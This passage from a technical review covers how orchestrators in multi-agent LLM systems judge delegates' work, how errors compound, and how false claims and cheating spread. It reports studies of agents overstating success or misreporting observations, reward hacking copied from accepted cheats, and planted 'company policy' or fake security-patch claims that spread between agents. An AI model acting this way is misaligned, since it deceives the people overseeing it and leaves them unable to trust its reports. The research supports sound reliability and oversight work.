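If the orchestrator in the example accepts 83% of live reports, the formula gives (0.83 − 0.20) ÷ 0.70, so 90% of the work is right. With these error rates, the raw acceptance rate understates quality when more than two-thirds of the work is right, as here, and overstates it when less than two-thirds is right. If a and r add up to nearly 1, the orchestrator accepts right and wrong work about equally often, and no correction can help.

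The corrected figure needs a confidence interval that allows for chance in both the live sample and the answer key. For a judge that passes 30% of wrong answers, rejects 10% of right ones and accepts 30% overall, Lee and colleagues need about 200 labelled examples, half right and half wrong, to get an interval narrower than ten percentage points. They suggest labelling ten of each first, then choosing the split that narrows the interval most. That split is meant for estimating overall quality, and it favours right examples when most work is right. A team worried mainly about false acceptance should label wrong ones instead. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which compares LLM judges with human review of live transaction agents, also argues that reported quality should be corrected for the judge's measured miss rate, not just published alongside it.

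### Why a report is weak evidence

A delegate reports on its own work, so a misunderstanding that spoiled the work will often be in the report too. The report is also short, and may give a conclusion such as "all tests pass" without the output showing which tests ran.

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) studies what goes wrong in agents' reports, using real conversations between developers and coding agents. It covers 339 claims where a user challenged the agent, and the agent then admitted the error or corrected the claim. The study sorted these claims by comparing each with the record of the run.

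| Problem | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | The agent reported "Done" after 225 tests passed, but it had pushed the changes to the wrong repository |
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | It reported 14 pending to-do items when the folder held ten |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | It presented one possible cause of silent audio as the established cause |
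| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | It reported a new fix "deployed and healthy" when the health check was for the previous version |

The shares add up to slightly more than 100% because some claims have more than one problem. Few of these agents invented their work. The 225 tests passed and the health check was real, but neither established what the report claimed. In the largest category, agents overstated how complete the work was in 110 claims. In 71, they promised behaviour under conditions the code did not handle, and in 56 they treated an intermediate result as proof of the final one. In one case, an agent tested a plugin against a stand-in for the real program, saw it start in 19 milliseconds, and told the user it should start normally, but it hung on the next try.

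To estimate how common the problem is, Yang and colleagues separately sampled 435 work reports and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them (37%). A hundred reports had two or more. The sessions come from public projects whose developers had agreed to log them, so the rate may differ inside companies. The rate also counts minor errors, such as a miscounted to-do list, the same as serious ones, such as a fix that never reached production. Still, the rate is high enough that an orchestrator should not treat a confident summary as proof.

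The researchers also built a detector, FaithDetector, on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It picks out the checkable claims in a report, compares each with the record of the run and cites evidence for its judgement. On 2,356 claims, it missed 13% of the unfaithful ones and wrongly flagged 2.2% of the faithful ones. The same model with the same records, asked only "Can you find any unfaithful claims in the report?", missed 40% and wrongly flagged 4.2%. So a current model can check reports well, but much less reliably without instructions on what to look for. Both versions had the full record, whereas an orchestrator may receive only the delegate's summary. The researchers caution that their labels may share some of the detector's errors.

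Their figures concern reports that people read, and there is less evidence on agents reporting to other agents. Lei and Lei (2026), in *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation*, re-checked ten fixes that a coordinating agent had announced to the other agents on a live platform, each with a "PASS" or an equivalent. They could not confirm four of the ten fixes in the files named in the announcements. Ten claims are far too few to establish a failure rate, and the 95% interval runs from about 12% to 74%. Lei and Lei operate the platform and did the checking themselves, and they checked only whether the code was present, not whether it worked.

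The four failures are also less serious than they sound. In two, the expected code was in a different file, and in one it was in a different directory. In the fourth, the code was later found within the area already searched, and the failing verdict could not be reproduced. The case therefore supports only the conclusion that an agent's statement of where it made a fix can be wrong. It is not evidence that 40% of announced fixes are missing.

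### Confident prose

An agent that fails without noticing usually writes the same closing message as one that succeeded. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined 9,876 simulated customer service runs, where the final state of a database showed whether the agent had done the task. In the airline and retail tasks, the agent claimed success in nearly half of the failed runs. For example, it might tell a customer a refund was on its way when the database held none.

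Advani then asked five models to tell these false successes from real ones, using five different prompts. Each judge was scored by AUROC, the chance that it finds a random false success more suspicious than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. No combination scored above 0.64, even when the judges had the full task specification. The best result came from Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose score rose from 0.58 to 0.64 when Advani removed the agent's closing message, apparently because that message had misled it.

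Judges were also much more suspicious of agents that admitted failure than of agents that wrongly claimed success. This is partly reasonable, because an admission is good evidence of failure. In a small follow-up test that better isolated the effect of tone, Advani rewrote honest admissions in a confident style, and about 20% to 25% of the verdicts flipped. The runs did contain usable warning signs. A simple classifier based on word frequencies caught 72% of the false successes when it flagged a tenth of all runs, compared with 13% for the best judge, although half of the classifier's alarms were false.

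The judge's prompt affects how much an answer's tone changes the verdict. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) tested this by making one of two competing answers sound more assertive. Under an ordinary prompt, this shifted the probability of the verdict by 4 to 11 percentage points. When the prompt had the judge reason through a set of quality criteria, the shift grew to 8 to 14 points, probably because assertive text scores well on criteria such as fluency and authority. Under the most resistant prompt, the shift was 2 points or less.

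A tidy status record can also mislead a judge. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tested whether judges notice outdated documents. When the judges saw an incomplete record alongside the documents, they missed problems they had caught from the documents alone. After a warning about the record's defect, three of the four judges caught the problems again, but they also raised false alarms again. They had switched from trusting the record to trusting the documents, without weighing one against the other. An orchestrator is in a similar position when it reads a delegate's checklist alongside the delegate's findings.

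### Leniency towards its own model family

Orchestrators and delegates often come from the same model family, as in Anthropic's Research feature, so a judge's preference for its own family's output is a direct concern. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) measures this preference on tasks where a program can check whether an output meets each requirement. For requirements that an output failed, the paper divides the rate at which a judge wrongly passes its own output by the rate at which it wrongly passes output from unrelated models, so a ratio of 1 means no favouritism.

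On coding problems, GPT-5 gave the right verdict 97% of the time but had a ratio of about 20, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right 95% of the time and had a ratio of 1.8. On simpler instructions such as "no commas", only two of the twelve judges showed a statistically clear preference. A model that misreads a problem when it writes the code will probably misread it the same way when it judges the code, which could explain the coding result without any favoritism. High overall accuracy can hide such a preference, whatever its cause, and an answer key built from other models' mistakes will make the orchestrator look stricter with delegates from its own family than it is.

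Some apparent favouritism arises because a strong model's failures are harder for any judge to spot. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) separates this effect from real favouritism by comparing each judge with other judges. Across six judging methods, GPT-5-mini accepted 23.3% of failed runs by agents of its own family and 8.7% of failed runs by others. But four other models showed almost the same gap. GPT-5-mini's was 2.1 points larger, a difference that could easily be chance. With the simplest of the six methods, the difference was 11 points, which is harder to dismiss. The other judge in the study, an older Qwen model, was stricter with its own family than the comparison predicted.

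Most of the other evidence does find that judges prefer their own model family. In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026), four judges scored agents that handle complaints, and each judge favoured its own family most, though GPT-5 did so least strongly. *GAUGE* (2026) puts the effect at 0.75 points on a seven-point scale for Claude Opus 4.8, with GPT-5.5 as the comparison. The ranking of the agents hardly changed, so the preference has little effect on a choice between agents, but an orchestrator that accepts anything above a fixed score would accept more work from its own family.

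Hiding which model wrote a report does little to stop a judge from favoring its own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every judge ranked its own medical answers higher than outside judges did, even when the names were hidden. Revealing the names reduced the bias by about 8%, though one would expect it to rise. The judges seem to favor the kind of answer they would write themselves. The only sure way to find out whether this affects an orchestrator is to include wrong reports from its actual delegates in the answer key and have a model from another family judge the same reports.

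### Where strong models judge well

Despite these biases, the best models came close to people on Peng and colleagues' test. The test used balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of right work accepted and the share of wrong work rejected. The orchestrator in the worked example would score 85%. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 94.7% on research reports, compared with 94.5% for the human annotators. On coding runs, which are about seven times as long, GPT-5.4 scored 89.4% and the annotators scored 90.5%.

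It is not obvious why Advani's judges, by contrast, did little better than guess. Most were older models, but they included Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose successor, Sonnet 4.6, scored 83% on Peng's coding runs. The question the judges were asked probably matters more than the age of the model. Peng's judges had to decide whether an output met one requirement that a person had written and checked for clarity, while Advani's had to decide whether a whole task had succeeded, on runs where the agent's own account was false. An orchestrator's usual task looks more like the second. The detector from Yang's team also suggests that the question matters, since breaking a report into claims made the same model far more accurate.

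Peng and colleagues also tried having the judge check several requirements at once. For research reports, this made little difference. For coding runs, every model they tested lost accuracy once it had to check four or five requirements together, often by more than ten points.

*Danus* (2026) reports an even better result from a multi-agent system for mathematics. An orchestrator assigns lemmas and examples to delegates, and a separate verifier judges each proof they submit. The verifier accepted almost no wrong proofs on the problems tested. In the rare exceptions, it let a few skipped steps through or accepted a proof that relied on a faulty published result, because it treats cited references as correct. A written proof contains nearly all the evidence needed to judge it, unlike a report on a software fix or a market, which contains very little.

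When strong judges err, they often accept partial evidence as complete. The study of mobile agents lists three common forms of false acceptance: a screen that only looks like the right one, a partly finished task, and a missed condition such as "cheapest" or a particular date. Peng and colleagues also found the opposite error, where a judge demands something the requirement didn't include. Once the answer key exists, sorting an orchestrator's errors into types like these takes little time and shows more about what to change in its instructions than the two rates do.

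### Right answers lost in merging

An orchestrator can judge each report sensibly and still lose the right answer when it combines them. Suppose three delegates research the same safety rule for coffee grinders. Two write long, fluent reports saying that no certificate is needed, and the third briefly notes that an amendment made one mandatory last year. If the orchestrator follows the majority or the most detailed report, the final text omits the amendment, and the reader can't tell that a delegate found it.

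*Beyond the Strongest LLM* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured this kind of loss. Four models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4) answered GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions. Each agent could propose an answer or vote for an existing one, and the agent whose answer won wrote the final version with all the other answers in view. At least one agent had the right answer on 95.5% of the questions, but the final answer was right on only 87.4%. Of the 25 wrong final answers, 16 were on questions that at least one agent had answered correctly, and on five of those at least two agents had.

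The group kept about 92% of the right answers available to it. It scored slightly higher than the best single model, which got 85.9%, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The 95.5% ceiling is generous, because with four options an agent will sometimes guess right, and no merging procedure could reliably recognise a lucky guess.

One of the lost answers concerned how many of six stars a telescope instrument could measure. Claude Sonnet 4 answered two, having worked out that the star Canopus is bright enough to overwhelm the detector. The others said three, and the group chose Gemini's answer for its "accurate and comprehensive reasoning". In the recorded reason for this choice, the voter credited Gemini's answer with noticing that Canopus would overwhelm the detector, but according to the paper, Gemini had missed this. Either the voter misread the answer or the paper's description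 is slightly wrong.

The agents also influenced each other. When they could see earlier votes, the answer that got the first vote won 67.8% of the time, compared with 54.1% when they could not. An orchestrator that reads one delegate's endorsement of another's report may be influenced in the same way, though this system decided by vote and had no single coordinator.

Later studies find larger losses. In *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging* (2026), the gap between what some agent knew and what the group reported was 13 to 14 points, and longer discussion did not close it. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), copies of a small model, Ministral-3-8B, debated hard arithmetic problems. At least one copy was right at the start in 53.0% of cases, but the group ended up right in 20.7%. Stronger models should do better, but orchestrators seem to make mistakes too. Mao,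 Qian and colleagues (2026) found in *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* that when one delegate contradicted another's response, orchestrators still acted on the contradicted response in 72.0% of cases on average.

A team can measure the loss in its own system with the same answer key. The team needs groups of reports, where each group addresses a single question and includes at least one report known to be right and one known to be wrong. The orchestrator merges each group, and the team counts how often the right answer is kept. Groups where the right answer is in the minority or in the shortest report are worth counting separately, because favoring the majority or the more detailed report does the most harm there.

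### Calibrating against people, and doing it again

Calibration means measuring the orchestrator's two error rates against human judgement and adjusting its instructions or thresholds until both rates are acceptable. Human reviewers should examine the work before they see the orchestrator's verdict, and preferably before they read the delegate's report, because confident prose can sway people too. Two reviewers should label at least part of the set independently. If they agree on only 90% of it, an orchestrator that disagrees with one of them on 8% may be doing as well as anyone could. Some labelled reports should be used only for the final measurement, because instructions tuned on a set of reports will look better on that set than on new ones.

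A team can't assume that test results for one model will hold for another. Peng and colleagues tried instructions that called for explicit and complete proof of each requirement. On coding runs, these raised the balanced accuracy of a smaller Qwen model by 11.8 points and lowered that of Kimi K2.6 by 9.2. Models with similar scores also fail on different items. Among GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.7, the overlap between any two models' errors averaged only 16% on research reports and 21% on coding runs. A team that swaps one for another may get the same overall error rate but mostly different errors.

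They also don't carry over to another kind of task. In the same study, GPT-5.4 judged coding runs strictly, often treating optional conditions as requirements, but tended to accept near matches in research reports. Claude Opus 4.7 showed the opposite pattern.

The correction that Lee and colleagues use still works if new delegates differ only in how often they make mistakes, because it allows the share of correct work to differ between the answer key and the live system. But it assumes that the orchestrator's two error rates stay the same, and a new style of report can change them. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) therefore advises correcting a score only where the labelled examples cover the agent in question, and otherwise reporting a range.

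It also recommends auditing a random sample of live work, chosen with known probabilities so that the team can estimate totals from what it finds. The sample needs to include rejected reports as well as accepted ones, or the audit will miss false rejections. If a team checks a random one in 20 accepted reports and finds three that are wrong, it can estimate that about 60 wrong reports were accepted. With only three found, the true number could be anywhere from about 12 to 175.

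## Calculating how errors build up and when delegation is worth it

Suppose a task has ten steps, a separate delegate carries out each one, and the result is right only if every step is. If each delegate errs 5% of the time and the errors are independent, the task succeeds with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. With twenty steps the probability falls to about 36%, and with fifty to about 8%. These probabilities are the same whether the delegates work in parallel or in sequence, provided the result needs every part.

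Error rates from real systems give similar numbers. *GraphFlow* (2026) found that 97.08% of the calls at the boundaries of its clinical workflows succeeded. At that rate, five calls would all succeed about 86% of the time, and ten calls about 74%. The true figures could be higher or lower, because one outage can make several calls fail together, and retries or staff fix some failures.

A market report with one wrong sales figure may still be useful, so requiring every step to be right can be too strict. For such work, the expected number of wrong parts (here 10 × 5% = 0.5) is more informative than the chance that every part is right.

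### An orchestrator that checks every step

Now add an orchestrator that reads each report and sends rejected work back to be redone. Three rates describe the system:

- p is the share of attempts that a delegate gets wrong, here 5%.
- s is the share of wrong work that the orchestrator catches, here 80%. It equals 1 minus the false acceptance rate.
- r is the share of right work that the orchestrator rejects, here 10%.

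These are the rates of the orchestrator in the worked example with 200 reports. On any one attempt, it accepts wrong work with probability p(1 − s), or 1%, and accepts right work with probability (1 − p)(1 − r), or 85.5%. In the other 13.5% of cases it rejects the work and the delegate starts again. Since a step ends only when the orchestrator accepts something, the error left in each step is

p(1 − s) ÷ [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − r)] = 0.010 ÷ 0.865 = 1.16%.

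The probability that ten such steps all come out right is (1 − 0.0116)¹⁰, or 89%. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) proves a general version of this result and shows that the expected number of attempts per step is 1 divided by the chance of acceptance, here 1 ÷ 0.865, or about 1.16. So the failure rate drops from 40% to 11% in exchange for 16% more delegate work, plus the work of producing the verdicts.

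A team rarely knows s precisely. In the 200-report example, the interval for false acceptance (10% to 35%) means that the ten-step task's success rate could be anywhere from 94% down to 82%. Halving either the delegates' error rate or the share of errors that the orchestrator misses would raise the success rate from 89% to about 94%. Halving false rejections would add less than one percentage point, because in this model a false rejection wastes a delegate's time but does almost no harm to the result.

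The 89% depends on seven assumptions.

| Assumption | If it is false |
|---|---|
| Every step must be right | Some errors do no harm, and 89% is too low |
| All steps have the same p, s and r | One hard step may cause most of the failures |
| Delegates with correct input err independently of each other | Errors with a common cause fall in the same runs, which leaves more runs free of errors |
| The verdict depends only on whether the work is right | Some convincing errors get through every time |
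| Each redo is a fresh, independent attempt | A delegate may repeat its error, and success can fall to 60% |
| The orchestrator allows unlimited redos | With a limit, some runs end without a result |
| The orchestrator splits the task and merges the results correctly | The 89% has to be multiplied by the chance that it does both |

If the orchestrator makes a mistake in splitting or merging on 5% of tasks, for instance, the 89% becomes 85%.

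The third assumption is the one that people most often criticise. *Maat* (2026) calls the simple multiplication useful only as intuition, because later agents reuse earlier errors and amplify them. They do, but this mainly increases the damage in runs that fail. It does not lower the chance of a perfect run, since a run has already failed when the first wrong piece of work gets through. The theorem in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* therefore needs the error rate only for steps whose predecessors were all correct. The chance of a perfect run even rises when errors cluster in the same runs. In the extreme case where all the errors fall in the same 5% of runs, an unchecked chain of ten steps succeeds 95% of the time instead of 60%.

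The calculation also assumes that the orchestrator checks the redone work. Many systems send flagged work back once and then move on, and for them *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026) gives a different model. Let f be the share of caught errors that the redo fixes, and b the share of wrongly rejected work that the redo breaks. Each step then comes out right with probability

(1 − p)(1 − r·b) + p·s·f,

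and checking helps only if p·s·f is greater than (1 − p)·r·b. With the rates above, f has to be more than about 2.4 times b. A delegate that fixes half of its real errors must therefore break less than 21% of the good work it gets back, or the system would do better without the orchestrator's checks. Good delegates make this condition harder to meet, because most of what the orchestrator sends back to them was right.

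### When the redo repeats the error

A delegate that misread the electrical safety rules for coffee grinders will quite possibly misread them again. Suppose that a delegate that is wrong stays wrong however often it tries, and one that is right stays right. The orchestrator then sees the same error repeatedly and has a new chance to accept it each time. With a false acceptance rate a = 1 − s, the chance that it accepts the error within m attempts is

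1 − (1 − a)^m,

which is 20% for one attempt, 49% for three and 89% for ten. With unlimited attempts it eventually accepts every error. The ten-step task is back at 60%, and the only effect of the orchestrator is to make it more expensive.

A limit on attempts turns some of the wrong results into runs that stop and need a person.

| Attempts allowed per step | Finishes, all right | Finishes with an error | Stops without a result |
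|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.9% | 2.6% | 76.5% |
| 2 | 54.1% | 11.3% | 34.5% |
| 3 | 59.3% | 17.1% | 23.6% |
| 10 | 59.9% | 34.9% | 5.2% |
| Unlimited | 59.9% | 40.1% | 0% |

Raising the limit from three attempts to ten adds less than one percentage point of right results and 18 points of wrong ones. *Bounded Loops* (2026), which gives the same formula, points out that published reliability figures usually leave out the number of attempts allowed. Two systems with identical delegates and checks but different attempt limits can therefore report their reliability in the same form and deliver work of very different quality.

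The 49% figure assumes that the orchestrator judges each resubmission independently. If its flip rate were near zero, it would keep rejecting an unchanged report, and the figure would stay near 20%. But the delegate usually writes a new report after reading the reasons for the rejection. *Bounded Loops* raises the possibility that false acceptance becomes more likely with each attempt as the delegate learns to satisfy the check, in which case 49% is too low.

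In most real systems, redoing a step presumably fixes some errors and repeats others. If half of the 5% error comes from steps that the delegate always gets wrong, and the rest is random, unlimited redos bring the success rate of the ten-step task to 73%. The share of repeated errors is worth measuring, and an engineer can do so by rerunning each delegate several times on tasks it got wrong and counting how often it is wrong again.

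A redo by a different model may not be independent of the first attempt. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both get a multiple-choice question wrong, they tend to choose the same wrong answer, especially if the models are accurate or come from the same developer. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. For human forecasters, it cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 from earlier research. Some correlation would arise between any sensible forecasters, because a surprising event makes all of them wrong in the same direction. But the gap is wide enough that using another model is a poor substitute for getting more evidence from a separate source.

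Shared errors limit the benefit of extra checks in the same way. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) treats the false acceptance rate as varying with the piece of work, rather than as fixed for each checker. If an orchestrator independently has a 20% chance of missing any given error on each check, requiring three checks to accept lets through 0.8% of errors. If it always misses the same 20% of errors, that share gets through however many checks are added.

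### A misread figure in a supply chain

Reid and colleagues invented a case that shows how much damage one error can do even when every later step is competent. A manufacturer uses four agents to plan its supply chain. The forecasting agent handles seasonal trends and complex market data well, but it misreads "10.5K units" of an important product as "105K" in a bar chart from a quarterly sales report.

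The procurement agent calculates the materials for 105,000 units and pays suppliers extra for fast delivery. After receiving the forecast and confirmation that the materials are on their way, the production agent moves workers from other product lines and books overtime. The logistics agent then reserves a fleet of trucks and warehouse space in three states. By the time managers notice the unusual activity, the company has committed millions to materials it does not need and disrupted its profitable lines.

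In the arithmetic above, this is one wrong step out of four. The other three agents did their jobs correctly, given what they received. The production agent even seemed to have two pieces of evidence for the large order, but one of them, the delivery confirmation, existed only because of the wrong forecast. An orchestrator that compared the production plan with the forecast and the purchase orders would have found all three consistent. To catch the error, it would have had to compare the forecast with something outside the chain, such as the previous quarter's sales, where a tenfold jump is obvious. Checking the forecast before anyone had ordered anything would also have cost the least.

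### How a false claim spreads between agents

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, borrow a model from the study of epidemics to describe such cascades. For each agent i, x(i) is the chance that it relies on a certain false claim. In the next round, that chance becomes

(1 − δ)·x(i) + (1 − x(i))·[1 − Π(1 − β·x(j))],

where the product runs over every agent j whose messages agent i reads. β is the chance that one message from an agent that relies on the claim passes it on, and δ is the chance that an agent drops the claim again, for example because it checks a source. The first part of the formula covers agents that already rely on the claim, and the second covers agents that pick it up. If an orchestrator holds a false claim, β is 0.67 and δ is zero, a delegate that reads only the orchestrator has a 67% chance of relying on the claim after one round and 89% after two.

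When few agents hold the claim, the model predicts that it will spread if β·ρ is greater than δ. Here ρ is the largest eigenvalue of the table recording who reads whom, and it grows with the density of connections. It is 2 for an orchestrator and four delegates that communicate only with it, and 4 for five agents that all read each other.

The researchers estimated β and δ by planting a meaningless code word in groups of five agents and tracking who repeated it over five rounds. The best fit for β was 0.67 with a central hub, 0.92 in a chain and 0.37 where all agents read each other's messages. δ was close to zero in every layout, so agents almost never dropped the code word. The curves fit closely, but each has two adjustable parameters and only four points to match. Repeating a code word is also not the same as believing an error. The fit was much looser on records of real attacks, where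 it typically missed by about 17 percentage points.

The warning rule also fails for one-way chains. No agent in such a chain reads from a later one, so ρ is zero and the rule predicts that nothing will spread. In these experiments, however, claims passed down the chains almost without loss. For a chain, a team should use the full formula or assume that whatever enters at the top will reach the bottom.

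Xie and colleagues planted an outdated notice about a change of data source in six popular agent frameworks. In five, every agent had adopted it by the end, and in the sixth, LangChain, 89% had. Some teams included a reviewer, but this did not stop the spread. This is close to a worst case because the researchers put the notice in the first agent's system instructions, which agents have good reason to trust.

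In CrewAI and LangGraph, the two frameworks with a central hub, a false claim planted in the hub reached every agent. When the claim was planted in a worker instead, the infection rate was only 15.9% in CrewAI and 9.7% in LangGraph, so the hub stops most of its workers' false claims. An owner who can't check everything should therefore start with the orchestrator's plan and summaries.

In a third experiment, the false claim arrived in an ordinary message. It rarely survived into the final output when stated plainly, infecting under 12% of outputs in most settings. When it came with a phrase such as "per company policy" or was presented as an urgent security patch, it infected 77% to 100% of outputs in every framework except CrewAI, where it infected 32% to 52%. Accidental errors seldom come with such signals of authority or urgency, so the low figures for plain claims are probably the better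 guide to honest mistakes. However, a delegate that writes "verified" next to a wrong number comes close to adding such a signal.

Their remedy is a layer of software between the agents. It splits each message into single claims and compares them with a record of claims it has confirmed. It passes on matching claims and sends contradictions back to the sender for correction. The layer has three modes for handling claims that the record neither supports nor contradicts. "Speed" forwards them with a warning label, "Balanced" verifies only those from influential agents, and "Strict" verifies them all.

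| Method | Outputs free of the false claim | Usable and free of it | Tokens per such output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents review their own work | 32% | 32% | 12,749 |
| Speed | 89% | 88% | 21,227 |
| Balanced | 93% | 91% | 30,844 |
| Strict | 94% | 93% | 57,610 |

Strict uses nearly three times as many tokens as Speed for five more points. Results on LangGraph, one of the hub layouts, were weaker than the averages, with all three modes keeping only 76.7% of outputs clean against the fake security patch. The software verified claims against a knowledge base that the researchers had built, and a company may have nothing comparable for its own questions.

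Tests that removed one part of the layer at a time showed that the blocking step was essential. A version that detected false claims but let them through kept 3.1% of outputs clean, compared with 2.2% for no protection, and used almost five times as many tokens. An orchestrator that flags a report as doubtful but merges it anyway is likely to get about as little benefit.

### Accepted cheating is contagious

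The agents in that study passed on a claim. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) found that agents also pick up ways of working from each other, including forbidden ones. Reward hacking means earning a passing grade by exploiting a flaw in the grading. The study ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents and gave each agent a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or stop and report the problem. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the test.

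Agents based on gpt-5.6-luna, the model used in most of the experiments, cheated 7% of the time when working alone. In teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, 94% of the agents that could see an accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Some of that gap could come from the problems themselves, since a cheat is more likely to appear on a problem that invites cheating. But in other experiments Vaid planted the record, so that only its contents differed. When the record held no cheats, 44% of the gpt-5.6-luna agents cheated, and a single accepted cheat raised that share to 96%. The same change took GPT-4.1 agents from 9% to 86% and gpt-5.6-terra agents from 17% to 58%.

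A negative verdict on the cheat reduced copying but did not stop it. When the record included a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, and 34% of the agents that then saw them still cheated. Vaid offers two compatible explanations, that agents treat acceptance as permission and that the record gives them a method. Every correct solution failed the faulty test, so a teammate's cheat was the only example of code that passed.

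The assumption that each redo is fresh may fail if the orchestrator sends back the rejected attempt with the new assignment, because the delegate may copy its errors. As an illustration, if a delegate errs 34% of the time after a rejected error and 5% of the time otherwise, the ten-step task succeeds 86% of the time instead of 89%. The loss is small because the orchestrator still catches most of the repeated errors. An accepted error does more harm, because the orchestrator may give it to every later delegate as an example to follow.

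In a layout with a central orchestrator, delegates normally see each other's work only when the orchestrator pastes an accepted report into the next assignment, or when they share a folder or a code repository. The wording of an assignment can also affect whether agents cheat. Single agents with no record to copy from cheated in 30 of 68 cases when their instructions mentioned that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Without that sentence, agents with an empty record cheated in 4 of 68. An orchestrator that tells its delegates exactly which check they have to pass may get work that passes it without achieving what the assignment was for.

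Cheating also spread without any verdicts. In networks of 256 agents that each saw the work of six neighbours, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Cheating also carried over to new problems within one conversation, where 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the gap shrank to 39% against 32%, which is a good reason to start a new context after a bad run. An honest agent's warning in the chat worked well if the cheat had no label, with 20% of agents cheating, but poorly if the cheat had been accepted, with 82% cheating.

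One model, Claude Opus 5.5, was unaffected and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid also cites a study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so the ranking of models may depend on the setting. Vaid's own tasks were all programming problems with one faulty test, and in most experiments the first cheat was planted. The results show that delegates' errors can depend heavily on what they see, but not how often this happens in ordinary work.

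### One agent against several in 260 configurations

The formulas compare delegation with and without checking. Whether to delegate at all is a separate question, and the largest controlled comparison comes from Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, which they have since revised and extended. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, in five layouts:

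- a single agent
- independent agents, whose answers the software joins together without comparing them
- a centralised layout, with an orchestrator and delegates
- a decentralised layout, in which agents debate with each other
- a hybrid, with an orchestrator and some direct exchange between delegates

One model was no longer available for two of the task sets, which left 260 configurations. All layouts had the same prompts, tools and total reasoning budget, so the agents in a team had to share the budget that a single agent had to itself.

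| Tasks | Single agent | Orchestrator and delegates | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | +80.8% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 31.9% | +0.2% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 62.1% | −1.2% |
| Software fixes | 52.2% | 50.6% | −3.1% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 27.8% | −19.2% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% | −50.3% |

The 80.8% gain was the best result for any layout, and the worst was a 70.0% loss, for independent agents on the Minecraft tasks. The average change over all the tasks and team layouts was −0.3%.

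Two examples explain most of the range in how much delegation helps. A financial question divides naturally, with one delegate reading regulatory news, another reading company filings and a third looking at operations. The orchestrator then combines findings that a single agent would have had to collect one at a time. To craft a wall in Minecraft, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves the stone to the crafting grid and crafts the wall. The orchestrator gave the recipe to one delegate, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third, although the recipe took one instant lookup and every agent could already see the inventory. Coordinating the delegates took tokens that the agents could have used for reasoning.

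Kim and colleagues also found that teams add less when a single agent is already good, with the turning point at a success rate of about 45%. On the two task sets they added later, this threshold correctly predicted whether a team would help in 94% of cases. The threshold is still rough, because it is the ratio of two coefficients and the numerator is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The researchers call these diminishing returns their most robust finding, but the term for them was not statistically significant after correction for the number of effects tested. The term that passed their strictest tests shows that teams also do well on tasks where a single agent does well. As the threshold predicts, none of the three task sets above 45% in the table gained from an orchestrator, but of the three below it, only financial analysis did. A weak single agent is therefore a reason to consider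 delegation, but does not guarantee that it will help.

This study also reports that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times and that an orchestrator limits this to 4.4 times. The researchers estimated both figures from the text that agents produced during the runs, as a measure of the extra work that coordination failures cause. The figures cannot be ratios of wrong answers, because the single agent fails on about 53% of tasks and 17 times that would be over 900%. The 17.2 figure is still puzzling, because the paper records no coordination failures for independent agents, which never communicate. The researchers also found no statistically significant link between this measure and success after accounting for the other features of a layout.

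The task-level measure is the share of tasks a team fails divided by the share a single agent fails, and the paper puts it at about 1.1 to 1.3. The published average success rates are 46.6% for a single agent, 46.3% with an orchestrator and 37.0% for independent agents, which give ratios of 1.01 with an orchestrator and 1.18 for independent agents. These averages match only the first four task sets. Over all six, the single agent averages about 45.5% and the team with an orchestrator 43.9%, a ratio of 1.03. A team with an orchestrator clearly does better than independent agents, but on average only about as well as a single agent.

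Because the budgets were equal, the study compares layouts fairly, but it is a poor guide to what a team can achieve with more tokens. Anthropic's Research feature, for example, did far better than a single agent, but such systems use far more tokens, and research questions are easy to split up. That result is compatible with the study's if much of the benefit of delegation comes from the extra tokens. The strongest models in the study were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and newer models would probably score above 45% on their own on more of these tasks.

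In a smaller experiment on web research, strong delegates under a weak orchestrator beat weak delegates under a strong one in all three model families, so the better model may be more useful as the delegate. The formulas suggest a reason. If redos are fresh attempts, lowering the delegate error rate p and improving checking help about equally, but if delegates repeat their errors, checking helps much less and a low p matters most.

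### Choosing between one agent and several

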